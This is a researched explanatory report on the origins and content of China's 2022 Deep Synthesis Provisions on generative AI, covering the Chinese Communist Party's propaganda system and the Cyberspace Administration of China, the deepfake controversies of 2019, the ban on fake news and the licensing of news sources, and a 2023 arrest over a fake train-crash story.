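# The Chinese Communist Party's propaganda system and the 2022 Deep Synthesis Provisions

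## What are the Deep Synthesis Provisions, and who made them?

The Deep Synthesis Provisions are China's first regulation devoted to AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Their full title is the Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is an official Chinese term for roughly what English speakers now call generative AI. It includes deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images, video or sound, most often a swapped face or a cloned voice. Companies that offer deep synthesis tools must label synthetic content, verify their users' identities and review what those users make. Neither the companies nor their users may use the tools to produce fake news.

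The Chinese Communist Party manages the media, publishing and online content through a group of party and state bodies called the propaganda system. The Central Propaganda Department, whose official English name is the Publicity Department, directs propaganda and supervises the media. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), also belongs to the system and drafted the Provisions. The Central Propaganda Department did not sign them, so evidence of any influence it had must come from documents, the offices that officials held, or the wording of the rule.

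### From draft to rule

The CAC published a draft for comment on 28 January 2022, under its own name only, with an explanatory note. Both appear in *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. In the note, the CAC says that it drafted the provisions, visited companies, research institutes and universities, and held a series of seminars with technical and legal experts. The note cites instructions from the party's Central Committee but does not mention the Central Propaganda Department.

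*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) reports that the CAC's Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law apparently drafted the provisions. Such a draft goes first to the CAC's other bureaus, then to other ministries and agencies, then to the public, and then back to the ministries. The CAC may consult more than a hundred outside experts on a single regulation. Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers shaped China's AI rules, and that the party leadership did not simply hand them down as edicts. But most of the drafting happened in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Central Propaganda Department saw the text while it circulated.

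A CAC office meeting adopted the final version on 3 November 2022. Three officials signed it on 25 November: Zhuang Rongwen for the CAC, Jin Zhuanglong for the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and Wang Xiaohong for the Ministry of Public Security. The CAC put it online on 11 December, according to the time stamp on a machine-translated copy of the page, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022). Joining gave the two ministries a supervisory role. Article 3 of the draft gave supervision only to the CAC and its local branches, but in the final text the telecommunications and police authorities also supervise, while the CAC coordinates.

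The Provisions are a departmental rule, which ranks below statutes and the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. Under Article 2, any law or administrative regulation that provides otherwise takes precedence. The draft set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for some breaches, but the final text sets no fines, and Article 22 leaves punishment to other laws and regulations.

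### What the rule covers, and whom

The official Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), has 25 articles in five chapters. Article 23 defines deep synthesis technology as the use of generative and synthesising algorithms, such as deep learning and virtual reality, to make text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and other online information. (The English version in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) has "generative sequencing algorithms", which is a slip: 合成 means synthesis.) The article then names six kinds of technology:

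- generating or editing text, for example by writing passages, changing their style or answering questions in dialogue
- generating or editing speech, including text-to-speech and voice conversion
- generating or editing other sound, such as music and background noise
- generating or editing faces, bodies and other biometric features in images and video, which is where face-swapping belongs
- generating, enhancing or restoring everything else in images and video
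- generating or editing digital characters and virtual scenes, for instance by 3D reconstruction

The list of covered technologies is open-ended, and it grew between the January draft and the version signed in November. The draft included question-and-answer dialogue and the enhancement and repair of images, but it did not explicitly name image generation and it left out digital characters. Sheehan points out that the Provisions technically already covered tools like ChatGPT when OpenAI released it five days after the signing, although the drafters had not foreseen how powerful or popular such tools would become. The Provisions are the first rule dedicated to deep synthesis, but a 2019 rule on online audio and video had already touched on deepfakes.

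The provisions define three parties and place duties on each. A provider offers a deep synthesis service, a technical supporter supplies the technology behind it, and a user makes or spreads content with it. If an app lets people swap faces using another company's model, the app's operator is the provider, the model company is the technical supporter, and whoever makes the clip is the user. The January draft counted technical supporters as providers, which would have given them all the duties of a public-facing service. The final text separates the two and gives each its own obligations. It also extends the definition of provider from organisations to individuals. Article 13 places duties on app stores as well, though they are not one of the defined parties.

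### The department and the regulator

The Central Propaganda Department has traditionally overseen the press. *Agencies Responsible for Censorship in China*, an overview the US government's Congressional-Executive Commission on China wrote before the department was enlarged in 2018, describes its methods. The department screens books and articles on party leaders, major political questions, diplomacy, ethnic groups and religion. It sends editors notices on which stories they may cover and what standpoint to take, and it makes them attend sessions on the correct approach to sensitive topics. When the overview was written, the department worked alongside state agencies that had the legal power to license publishers and broadcasters.

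A reorganisation of party and state in March 2018 ended part of that division. China Media Project's *When Reform Means Tighter Controls* (2018) translates the relevant sections of the plan. The Central Committee abolished the state agency for press, publishing, radio, film and television and moved its press, publishing and film duties into the Central Propaganda Department. The department now makes policy for the news and publishing industries and supervises the content of what they publish, using the name National Press and Publication Administration externally. Radio and television administration went to a new agency under the State Council, but the merged national broadcaster answers to the department. Article 24 of the Provisions therefore refers online publishers to "press and publication" authorities that are, at national level, the Central Propaganda Department.

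The CAC grew out of the same system. In May 2011 the State Council set up a State Internet Information Office to clean up the internet and manage online news. It began as a sub-office of the State Council Information Office, which was only the government name of a party body, the External Propaganda Office. The internet office's first director also ran the External Propaganda Office and was a deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department, according to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022).

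In 2014 the leadership broke up the External Propaganda Office. According to *Xi's centralisation of external propaganda*, by the Czech research project Sinopsis, the internet part became the staff office of a new party group on cybersecurity under the party leader, Xi Jinping, and took the English name Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The Central Propaganda Department absorbed the rest. The CAC's origins kept it close to the department, but it now had a separate line to the top leadership. Sinopsis suggests one reason for this was that internet policy also involves security agencies and other bodies outside propaganda, and someone had to coordinate them.

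The 2018 reform turned Xi's group into a permanent commission, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The commission's office and the CAC are officially one institution with two nameplates. The institution serves the commission under its party nameplate and uses its state nameplate to issue rules and punish companies, as when it fined the ride-hailing firm DiDi US$1.2 billion in 2022. Statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law give it state powers, but the State Council's list of its offices places the CAC directly under the party's Central Committee. Unlike an ordinary ministry, the CAC does not publish its budget or organisational structure.

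This arrangement leaves some doubt about the rank of the Provisions. Departmental rules come from State Council agencies, and DigiChina asks whether the CAC can issue them, since it formally seems not to be one. The CAC publishes its rules as departmental rules, and the government's website lists the Provisions among the documents of State Council departments. The question may also be less pressing here than for rules the CAC issues alone, because two ordinary ministries also signed the Provisions.

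The CAC has been close to the Central Propaganda Department but has also competed with it. Smith and Logan, writing for Australia's Lowy Institute in August 2018, described decades of turf wars over the Chinese internet. They found that in its early years the CAC struggled to assert itself against bodies with more resources, including the department and the industry and public security ministries. Both ministries signed the Provisions in 2022, but the department did not. By then the CAC had gained money, staff and functions from its 2018 upgrade, so the earlier rivalry is a poor guide to relations in 2022. It is still evidence against treating the CAC as a mere branch of the department.

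### Zhuang Rongwen's two posts

Zhuang Rongwen, who signed for the CAC, is the most direct link between it and the Central Propaganda Department. Tozer (2018), in *China Has Named a New Cyberspace Czar to Police Its Internet*, reported his appointment as CAC director on 1 August 2018. He had just been running the press administration inside the Central Propaganda Department, and he remained a deputy head of the department. The US-China Business Council's *Cyberspace Administration of China/ Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission* (2021), a directory accurate as of April 2021, lists both posts. On 8 August 2022, DigiChina observed that the CAC's website introduced him first as deputy director of the Central Propaganda Department and only third as director of the CAC.

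Zhuang signed the Provisions as CAC director on 25 November, three and a half months after the August evidence. He still held that office in spring 2025, when China Daily (2025) reported his speech to a forum of internet media. He was very likely also still a deputy head of the department when he signed, but this is inferred from the August evidence, and the department's leadership was changing that autumn. Caixin's *Communist Party Appoints New Head of Publicity Department* (2022) reported on 27 October, a week before the CAC adopted the Provisions, that Li Shulei had taken over.

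Zhuang's writing shows that the CAC shared much of the department's mission. Soon after his appointment, he published an essay in the party's theoretical journal calling for fuller party control over online information and more "positive energy", the party's phrase for uplifting content. DigiChina's *China’s New Top Internet Official Lays Out Agenda for Party Control Online* (2018) translates the essay. The CAC's structure fits this agenda, since the 2021 directory lists one bureau for disseminating online news and another for online comment.

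This evidence shows that the department and the CAC shared personnel and a purpose, which makes it hard to believe that the department's leaders knew nothing of the Provisions. It doesn't show that the department drafted or ordered them. The double post is a standing arrangement. The first head of the internet office had one in 2011, long before deepfakes were a concern in Beijing, and Zhuang would have held his whatever rule the CAC was issuing.

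The department had also signed an earlier document on algorithms. In September 2021, it joined the CAC and seven other bodies in issuing the *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms*, as DigiChina translates the title. That document set out principles rather than binding rules, so the comparison is loose, but it makes the absence of the department's signature in 2022 slightly more significant.

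### Article 4

The wording of the Provisions shows their connection to the propaganda system more clearly than the signatures do. Under Article 4, anyone providing a deep synthesis service must obey the law, respect social morality and ethics, and keep to the correct "political direction, public opinion orientation and value orientation" (政治方向、舆论导向、价值取向). "Public opinion orientation" here means steering public opinion in the direction the party judges correct, though an English reader could take it to mean nearly the reverse, paying attention to what the public thinks. The machine-translated copy of the CAC's page has "public opinion guidance", which is less literal but easier to understand.

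The phrase comes from the management of news media. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China quotes an older notice that told provincial satellite television channels to "firmly observe correct guidance of public opinion" and to follow the local propaganda departments when reporting on sensitive events. In passages translated by China Media Project, the 2018 reform plan sets the same requirement for the new national broadcaster. The party openly treats these outlets as its mouthpieces. Article 4 applies the requirement to the makers of face-swapping apps and chatbots, products that have no editorial line in the ordinary sense.

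The demand's legal force is uncertain. Sheehan classes it as "broad ideological guidance", separate from the specific prohibitions. The January draft listed the articles whose breach the authorities could punish, and Article 4 was not among them. Article 22 of the final text covers any violation by a provider or technical supporter, including violations of Article 4, but a penalty still needs a basis in another law. Article 4 bound both providers and users in the draft, but the final text dropped users from it.

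The three "correct" orientations are the same in both versions. The CAC was already using this language from the propaganda system in the text it issued alone in January 2022, nine months before Li Shulei took over the Central Propaganda Department and before either ministry had signed anything. It is not known whether anyone at the department asked for the phrase, but given its history, the CAC would probably have used it without being asked.

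## Which worries about deepfakes and public opinion led to the rule?

Deepfakes became a public issue in China in 2019, first through a celebrity face-swap video and then through an app that let anyone make one. People argued mostly about copyright, privacy and who may use a person's face. By the end of the year the CAC was calling deepfakes a risk to political security as well, and in December 2020 the party's Central Committee asked for rules on them. When officials took up deepfakes, they were already in a dispute with news apps over who decides what the public reads.

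### Algorithms and public opinion before deepfakes

Toutiao is an app that uses an algorithm to pick news for each reader. ByteDance, which later created TikTok, launched it in 2012, and by 2016 it was China's most popular news app. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its users values. The party's main newspaper, the People's Daily, replied the same month that editors-in-chief were even more necessary in an age of algorithms, as Sheehan recounts.

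The newspaper continued its criticism in July 2017 with "News Must Not Be Hijacked By Algorithms", which China Media Project translated. In September its website ran three critical articles in three days. The first was titled "We cannot allow algorithms to decide content", according to The China Story's *Arguing with Robots*. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to stop offering Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologised in public.

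Some complaints were ordinary ones about vulgar content, copyright and misleading medical advertisements. But China Media Project suspected that the party also feared readers would use such apps to filter out the messages it wanted them to absorb. Sheehan adds that the party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but Toutiao had handed that choice to software.

On 25 January 2019, Xi Jinping led the Politburo to the offices of the People's Daily for a study session on the media. He told party media to explore using AI at every stage of news work, and to steer "algorithms" with mainstream values to guide public opinion better. Xinhua's official English summary, *Xi stresses integrated media development* (2019), mentions AI but omits the line on algorithms, which appears in the full Chinese text. A Shanghai Jiao Tong University party newsletter reprinted that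 text in March 2019. The party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, published the speech the same month, according to the Indian research centre CCAS.

Xi's main concern was how party media could keep their influence when many people, especially the young, got their news from apps and social media. He did not mention deepfakes, but he warned that a single picture or video could spread explosively within hours and greatly affect public opinion, and that the harm could be hard to foresee. He wanted one standard for old and new media. He also told his audience to keep to the "correct" orientations in politics, public opinion and values, and all three later went into Article 4 of the Provisions.

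### The face swaps of 2019

The first Chinese deepfake scandal, in February 2019, involved a television drama rather than politics. An internet user known as "Face Change Bro" (换脸哥) posted a clip from the 1994 series *Legend of the Condor Heroes* in which he had replaced the face of the actress Athena Chu with that of another actress, Yang Mi. The clip went viral, and viewers argued about copyright, actors' incomes and the ethics of AI. Within two days he had taken it down and apologised, saying that everyone should respect copyright and likeness rights.

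Legislators reacted quickly. Sheehan reports that in April a subcommittee of the national legislature, which was then revising the civil code, announced an amendment against using "information technology fabrication" to infringe people's likeness rights. The subcommittee said that "some ministries" had raised the problem of deepfakes and asked it to address face-swapping. The legislature later adopted the amendment, which protected people against misuse of their faces but did not deal with fake news or require companies to label anything.

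In August a face-swapping app called Zao appeared, and within days it was the most-downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store. It let users put their own faces into short film clips. Critics worried about what Zao would do with users' data and about misinformation. Journalists asked the CAC's deputy director whether the regulator would step in.

In November the CAC, the Ministry of Culture and Tourism and the broadcasting regulator issued the Provisions on the Management of Online Audiovisual Services. The rule banned the use of deep learning to make or spread fake news and required conspicuous labels on audio and video that was not real. Sheehan thinks it was probably a hurried response to the outcry over Zao, and The Diplomat also links the two. An analysis that the CAC reposted on its website praised the rule for meeting the "urgent demands" of the public.

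In a published question-and-answer session explaining the rule, an official of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) said that China had 759 million online video users. Online audio and video already carried risks such as illegal content and violations of people's rights, the official said, and deepfakes concentrated and amplified those risks. The official warned that people might use the technology to endanger national security, destroy social stability, disrupt social order or infringe the rights of others. This could create risks to "political security" (政治安全), national security and public security, the official said. The party uses "political security" to mean above all the security of its own rule.

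The official mentioned neither Zao nor privacy by name, although "the rights of others" could cover privacy. The session also included two demands that later appeared in the deep synthesis rules. Providers had to carry out a security assessment before launching audio or video services with "media properties or social mobilisation functions", and both providers and users had to follow the three correct orientations. The CAC was thus applying this propaganda formula to synthetic video three years before it finished the Provisions.

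By then the CAC had also begun to study the technology. In early 2019 it asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body of companies, universities and government institutes, to set up a Cyberspace Technical Committee. A think tank under the industry ministry led the committee, which chose three subjects for its first year: recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, and the use of AI to detect illegal content. In January 2020 the committee began asking companies for examples of software that created or detected deepfakes. It also drafted ways to evaluate detection tools and built a prototype system for managing fabricated video. Sheehan, who worked from the committee's slides, could not establish how much this work influenced the later rule. But the choice of subjects suggests that the CAC saw deepfakes as one of several problems with online content.

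### The party asks for a rule

On 7 December 2020 the Central Committee published a five-year plan for law-making. DigiChina's *Implementation Outline for the Construction of a Rule of Law Society (2020-2025)* (2020) translates parts of it. According to Sheehan, the plan was the first party policy document to call specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

The Central Committee's request for rules on deepfakes is half a sentence in a long list. According to Xinhua's report on the outline, it wanted rules for new forms of media, such as livestreaming, self-published accounts and question-and-answer communities, and for new technologies "such as recommendation algorithms and deepfakes". That sentence is about online information services, and the next is about data security and the development of AI in general. The Central Committee gave no reason for its interest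 in deepfakes, but it grouped them with media rather than with AI in general.

On 18 March 2021, before the new rule, the CAC announced that it and the police had summoned internet companies for talks about voice-based social apps and deepfakes. Xinhua's *China strengthens security assessment of voice software, apps involving 'deepfake' tech* (2021) reported that 11 companies were summoned and that they had not completed the required security assessments. They included Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Kuaishou and Xiaomi, according to Caixin's *Clubhouse Knockoffs, ‘Deepfakers’ Land on Cyber Regulator’s Radar* (2021). The CAC also wanted app makers to notify it before they launched services that could influence public opinion.

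The CAC's list included both voice-chat and face-swapping apps. Clubhouse, an American app for live group conversations, was briefly popular in China that winter, and users discussed Xinjiang, Taiwan and Hong Kong on it until the authorities blocked it in February. Chinese companies then made their own versions. The face-swapping app on the list was Quyan, and some of its users had made viral images and videos by swapping faces with well-known politicians and celebrities.

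The CAC's statement linked deepfakes and audio apps like Clubhouse by their "properties of public opinion" and "capacity for social mobilization", the legal test for services that could sway opinion or lead people to act together. Fabrication can't have been the link, because nobody on Clubhouse was faking anything. The statement is probably the clearest sign before the draft rule that the regulator saw deepfakes as a problem of public opinion. The state-run Global Times' *Chinese regulator summons major internet platforms for talks on content authenticity* (2021) gave the official purpose as protecting national security and social order.

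### What the Central Propaganda Department signed

The Central Propaganda Department first appears by name in this history in September 2021, when it and eight other bodies signed guidance on algorithms. The nine bodies warned that unreasonable uses of algorithms challenged "ideological security", fairness and the rights of internet users. They wanted to prevent people from using algorithms to interfere with public opinion, and to have specialists assess algorithms for ideological risks. They also told companies to use algorithms to spread "positive energy" more accurately and effectively.

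The signatories borrowed three phrases that Xi had used in January 2019 to sum up online media policy: positive energy is the general requirement, keeping control is the hard principle, and using the internet well is the real skill. Xi presented the third as his new addition. All three appear in the guidance's Chinese text, which DigiChina prints below its translation.

Under the guidance, the CAC was also to set up a long-term mechanism to supervise algorithms jointly with propaganda departments and several other authorities. Neither the draft nor the final text of Article 3 of the Provisions gives propaganda departments such a role.

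Some of the guidance's wording closely matches the January 2022 draft. Point 12 of the guidance asks for the three correct orientations in the use of algorithms and ends by calling for them to be guided "upward and for good" (向上向善). Article 4 of the draft also includes the three orientations and ends with the same four characters. The CAC may well have taken the sentence from the guidance, which the department had approved four months earlier. But the orientations had already appeared in Xi's speech and in the 2019 audiovisual rule, which the department did not sign, so the match is weak evidence that the department influenced the draft.

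The guidance shows that the department wanted to keep algorithms from disturbing public opinion. One can infer that it would also have objected to fabricated political videos, but the guidance never mentions deepfakes and isn't evidence that the department asked for a rule against them.

### The reasons given in January 2022

The CAC gave three reasons for a new rule in its note to the draft, which DigiChina reproduces in Chinese. The first was obedience to the party. The CAC cited the call for a cleaner internet in the 2017 report of the 19th Party Congress and a request the Central Committee made in December 2020. It did not cite the guidance that the Central Propaganda Department had signed.

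The second reason was that deep synthesis was already causing harm. The CAC wrote that lawbreakers were using it to make and spread illegal information, damage other people's reputation and honour, and impersonate people for fraud, which hurt the public and could even endanger national security and social stability. The CAC named no cases, but The Diplomat reports that in 2021 the Chinese authorities found criminals turning photos from the internet into moving faces, which they used to open online payment accounts illegally.

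The third reason is that the CAC wanted a single set of rules that was more systematic and easier to apply. Three earlier sets, including the audiovisual rule, already covered parts of the subject.

The stated reasons do not mention public opinion, or privacy and likeness, the main themes of the 2019 scandals. The draft's articles address all three. For example, Article 6 forbade content that violated privacy or likeness rights, Article 12 required the separate consent of anyone whose face or voice a user edited, and Article 20 required a security assessment for new products that could influence public opinion.

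### From "deepfake" to "deep synthesis"

The Central Committee had asked for rules on deepfakes (深度伪造, literally "deep forgery"), but the CAC drafted rules on "deep synthesis" (深度合成). The new term came from Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, whose policy institute published a report on AI-generated content in May 2020. Tencent also owned streaming platforms, a film studio and online games, so it had many uses for the technology and much to lose from a strict rule.

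Tencent's researchers argued that calling all such content deepfakes was "amateur and unscientific", because the word made useful technology sound sinister. They proposed "deep synthesis" instead and described its uses in entertainment, education and healthcare. They accepted that the technology could help people commit fraud, spread misinformation and interfere in elections, and that some regulation might be necessary. But they asked governments not to rush, and said they believed the technology would not "erode truth in society".

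According to Sheehan, the term "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before the report. The Central Committee still wrote "deepfake" in December 2020, and Xinhua used the word in March 2021 to describe the CAC's talks with companies. The CAC must therefore have settled on the new term in the ten months before the draft.

Sheehan (2023) writes in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that Tencent "managed to introduce and popularize" the term "deep synthesis", but in 2024 he called it a mystery how the term entered the drafting. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or officials may have picked it up from the policy debate.

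Sheehan also suggests that Tencent's report may have backfired by showing officials, who had been thinking mainly of face-swapping, what else the technology could do. The draft then covered text generation and image enhancement, which few people would call deepfakes. This is plausible, but Sheehan notes that the regulators may have planned a broad rule anyway. The audiovisual rule, which the CAC issued six months before Tencent's report, offers some support for that. It already applied to "new technologies and applications" such as deep learning and virtual reality, and the draft's definition of deep synthesis names the same two examples. Tencent may have helped extend the rule to text and still images, but the CAC had already gone beyond face swaps in audio and video.

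### Information control, privacy or ambition?

Sheehan's two papers also seem to differ on why the party worried about deepfakes. In 2023 he wrote that between 2017 and 2019 the party had identified them as "a major threat to its information environment". In 2024 he wrote that recommendation algorithms had threatened the online content environment, whereas deepfakes "first arose as a threat to citizen privacy and 'likeness rights'". But elsewhere in the 2024 paper he traces both regulations to the party's long-standing concerns about online content.

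The difference between the two accounts is mostly one of timing. The scandal of February 2019 and the civil-code amendment that followed were about the use of people's likenesses. Nine months after the scandal, the CAC explained the audiovisual rule in terms of political security. But privacy may not have come first even in 2019. Sheehan found that the earliest article on deepfakes in Chinese state media appeared in August 2018, half a year before the face-swap video. It covered an American military research project to detect fake videos. Chinese journalists later borrowed heavily from American research on deepfakes, in which disinformation was a major theme. Some officials may have been thinking about disinformation before the scandal, though a single newspaper article is thin evidence for that.

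Privacy concerns explain the timing of the first measures better than they explain the Provisions. The civil code already protected people's likenesses, and a rule mainly about consent would not have needed a test for influence on public opinion. The draft also required companies to refute rumours made with their tools and report them to the CAC.

Fraud was a real problem, but it appears late in the official documents. The CAC did not mention it when explaining the audiovisual rule in 2019, and the 2021 guidance does not include it. Identity checks and labels on cloned voices might help against impostors, but fraud does not explain why a voice-cloning service should keep to the correct political direction.

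The remaining motive is control of information, which Sheehan ranks as the first goal of all China's early AI rules. The evidence for it is good, but the rule's phrases about national security, stability and public opinion orientation are only weak evidence of its particular purpose, because Chinese regulators put them into rules on many subjects. The stronger evidence is the CAC's statement that deepfakes amplified existing risks and its decision to treat face-swapping apps and Clubhouse imitators as one problem.

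The CAC's own ambition may also have contributed to the rule. Sheehan regards the Central Committee's request of December 2020 as a success for the CAC's "policy entrepreneurship". The agency had spent 2019 working on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and a year later the Central Committee named both together. If he is right, the first reason in the note is partly circular, because the CAC was carrying out instructions it had helped bring about. The CAC had also issued the audiovisual rule jointly with the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator, but neither of them signed the Provisions.

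The CAC's ambition is hard to separate from its concern about information control. Its main job is to control online content, so it stood to gain if the leadership saw deepfakes as a content problem. Its officials may also have believed that deepfakes were one.

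## How does the fake-news ban tie synthetic media to licensed news?

Article 6 of the Provisions bans fake news made with deep synthesis. It also allows websites to repost synthetic news only from a "source unit", a news outlet on an official list kept by the CAC. This restriction applies even to accurate reports. Neither rule was in the January 2022 draft, which banned "false information" in general.

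### Article 6, clause by clause

Article 6 begins by banning all organisations and individuals from using deep synthesis to make or spread information that laws or administrative regulations prohibit. They also may not use it for prohibited activities, such as endangering national security, harming the nation's image, disturbing economic or social order, or infringing other people's rights.

The draft had a similar list of activities, but it did not mention the nation's image. It also listed forbidden content: incitement to subvert state power, pornography, false information, and material that violated people's reputation, likeness, privacy or intellectual property. The final text drops that second list and relies on other laws to define what is illegal.

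The official text of Article 6 lists harming the nation's image (损害国家形象) as an example of something that other laws already prohibit. On a literal reading, an unflattering synthetic video of China therefore breaks Article 6 only if it also breaks another law. But the drafters also included the nation's image in Article 15, which requires companies to carry out a security assessment of any tool that can generate objects or scenes touching on it. The Provisions do not explain what harms the nation's image, and Hamilton (2023), in *China arrests ChatGPT user for creating a fake news story*, points out that many of the banned categories are only vaguely defined.

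The article also bars providers and users from using deep synthesis to produce, reproduce, publish or transmit "fake news information" (虚假新闻信息). The 2019 audiovisual rule had already banned deepfake news in sound and video, so the main change was to add text and still images. The English version of the reposting rule in AGORA could be taken as a duty to republish official news. The Cyberspace Administration of China's Chinese text is clearer, requiring anyone who reposts news made with deep synthesis to repost, "according to law", what a source unit has published.

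### Fake news and false information

The Provisions do not define fake news information. The nearest definition is of news information, in the CAC's 2017 rules on online news (DigiChina, *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations*, 2017). It covers reporting and comment on politics, the economy, military matters, foreign affairs and other public affairs, and on sudden social incidents. Fake news information is presumably false reporting or comment on those subjects.

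The definition of news includes comment, which is often opinion and so hard to call false, and "other public affairs," which could cover almost anything. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2017) found the definition vague when the rules came out, and noted that China had no law specifically on news.

Article 11 uses a broader term, "false information" (虚假信息). If a provider discovers that someone has used its service to make or spread false information, it must promptly refute the rumour, keep records and report to the CAC and other authorities. This duty would cover a fake video of a flood, which would be news information, and also a fake screenshot of an actor's social media post, which probably would not.

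In the draft, both the ban and the duty to refute rumours covered "false information". The final text narrowed the explicit ban to fake news and left the duty broad. The ban may not have shrunk much in practice, because Article 6 also prohibits anything other laws forbid, which includes many kinds of falsehood.

### Who may publish news

Under the 2017 rules, anyone who offers news information to the public online needs a licence, whether they use a website, an app, a blog, a public account or a livestream. The rules cover gathering and publishing news, reposting it, and running a platform where others spread it.

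The licence to gather and publish is the hardest to get. Only news organisations, companies they control, and bodies under a news or propaganda department can apply. Private capital may not enter newsgathering, though a private company can repost news or run a platform for it, as Tencent does. Nobody may set up an online news service with foreign capital, even as a joint venture. The editor-in-chief must be a Chinese citizen. The CAC or its provincial offices issue the licences for three years at a time, and can fine unlicensed services 10,000 to 30,000 yuan.

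A companion regulation, in force since December 2017, requires a separate check of new technology when a licensed news service adds functions with "a news or public opinion nature or social mobilization capabilities". According to DigiChina's *Security Assessment and Management Regulations Concerning New Technologies and New Applications* (2017), the service must assess the risks in writing before using the technology. It then has ten working days to ask the CAC or a provincial office for an official assessment, which can take another 45. A news site introducing a synthetic presenter would probably have to go through this process. The Provisions use nearly the same test for deep synthesis products in general, but without the word "news".

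### The list of source units

A licensed site may repost news only from state-approved outlets, and the CAC publishes a list of them. China Media Project (2021) says the list is meant to control news at its source, before it spreads through commercial websites and social media. The 2016 list had about 340 outlets. The October 2021 list, which was in force when the Provisions were signed, has 1,358, according to The Fiji Times (2021). Much of the growth came from official accounts on WeChat and Weibo.

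The latest list, dated 14 August 2025, has 1,456 source units by China Media Project's count: 286 central, 1,074 provincial and 96 government platforms. Lingua Sinica's *Whitelist Wipeout* (2025) gives the total as 1,459.

The CAC said in 2021 that outlets on the list had to keep to the same three "correct" orientations as in Article 4, so those orientations also affect which outlets' synthetic news other websites may carry.

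The CAC also said it had removed outlets that no longer qualified, performed poorly or lacked influence. The business magazine Caixin, which many readers consider one of China's most credible news sources, disappeared from the list that year. China Media Project cautions against overstating the change, since Caixin already limited reposting and could continue reporting. In 2025 the CAC dropped Sanlian Life Weekly, a respected magazine that had recently published investigations into flooding in Beijing and arrests by police from other regions. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that its removal was connected to those investigations.

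A licence does not put an outlet on the list. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China released guidance for local authorities* (2025) describes a scheme in which platforms display the licences of approved news accounts. They had marked 13,516 accounts with a red "V" by 25 July 2025, according to GMT8 Press (2025). This is far more than the 1,456 source units, though the two numbers are not directly comparable because one outlet can run several accounts.

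### An accurate report with a synthetic presenter

Suppose a website with a reposting licence wants to carry an accurate report on a provincial budget, read by a synthetic presenter. The website may repost the video if a listed provincial newspaper made it. It must name the source, the original author and the editor, keep the original title, and not distort the content. The video also needs any label the Provisions require.

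If an unlisted account made the same video, the website would not be allowed to repost it. The report is true, so the ban on fake news does not apply, but the reposting rule depends on who published the report. Labelling the presenter as synthetic would not help, because Article 6 makes no exception for labelled content. The website would have to use a source unit's report on the budget instead.

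This interpretation is based on the text of Article 6, not on a decided case. The article does not specify who must follow the reposting rule. The words "according to law" seem to refer to the 2017 rules, which place the duty on news services, so someone who only shares the video with friends may not be covered.

The 2017 rules would also have blocked the unlisted account's report if a human had read it aloud. Article 6 therefore probably adds little to the law on reposting, but it rules out the argument that AI-made reports fall outside the licensing system. Under the 2017 rules, a news service that reposts from an unapproved source risks a warning or, in serious cases, a suspension of its news updates and a fine of 5,000 to 30,000 yuan.

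### Article 24 and the press authorities

In DigiChina's translation, Article 24 of the draft only gave the CAC the power to interpret the rule. The final text replaced it with a requirement that providers and technical supporters engaged in online publishing, cultural activities or audiovisual programmes also follow the rules of the press, culture and broadcasting authorities.

The national press authority has been part of the Central Propaganda Department since the 2018 reform, so a company that publishes AI-written books online has to satisfy the department's rules as well as the CAC's. But Article 24 only preserves powers that the department already had. The 2017 news rules contain a similar clause, so the drafters may have used a standard formula. There is no public evidence that the press authority asked for the change.

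The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issues news licences, so Article 24 also does not give the department control over licensing. The department's formal role in online news mostly concerns staff. The 2017 rules require online reporters to hold a press card from the national press authority. In July 2026 the CAC published a revised draft of the general regulation on internet services, one of the legal bases of the Provisions. Under that draft, the press authority and the CAC would set the qualifications for online news staff.

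### The Gansu train crash and later cases

On 25 April 2023, police in Pingliang, in the northwestern province of Gansu, found an online article about a made-up train accident that it said had killed nine people in the city. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Man Uses ChatGPT To Create Fake News, Arrested* (2023) reports that other versions of the story named other cities in the province. Police traced 21 accounts on a blogging platform owned by the search company Baidu to a man surnamed Hong, who ran a media company in southern China. The posts had drawn more than 15,000 clicks and earned him some money.

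Hong told police he had fed elements of old trending stories into ChatGPT. It produced different versions of the same article, which got past the platform's check for duplicates, according to the South China Morning Post's *China detains man for allegedly generating fake train crash news*.

*China makes first arrest of man using ChatGPT* (2023), a report by the state broadcaster CGTN, called this the first such case since the Provisions took effect. But the Provisions leave punishment to other laws, and the police accused Hong of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a much older criminal offence that the authorities had extended to online rumours in 2013. Headlines reported an arrest, but the police statement referred to "criminal coercive measures", which Hamilton explains as temporary limits on a suspect's freedom. CGTN reported that the case needed further investigation, and no verdict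 seems to have been published.

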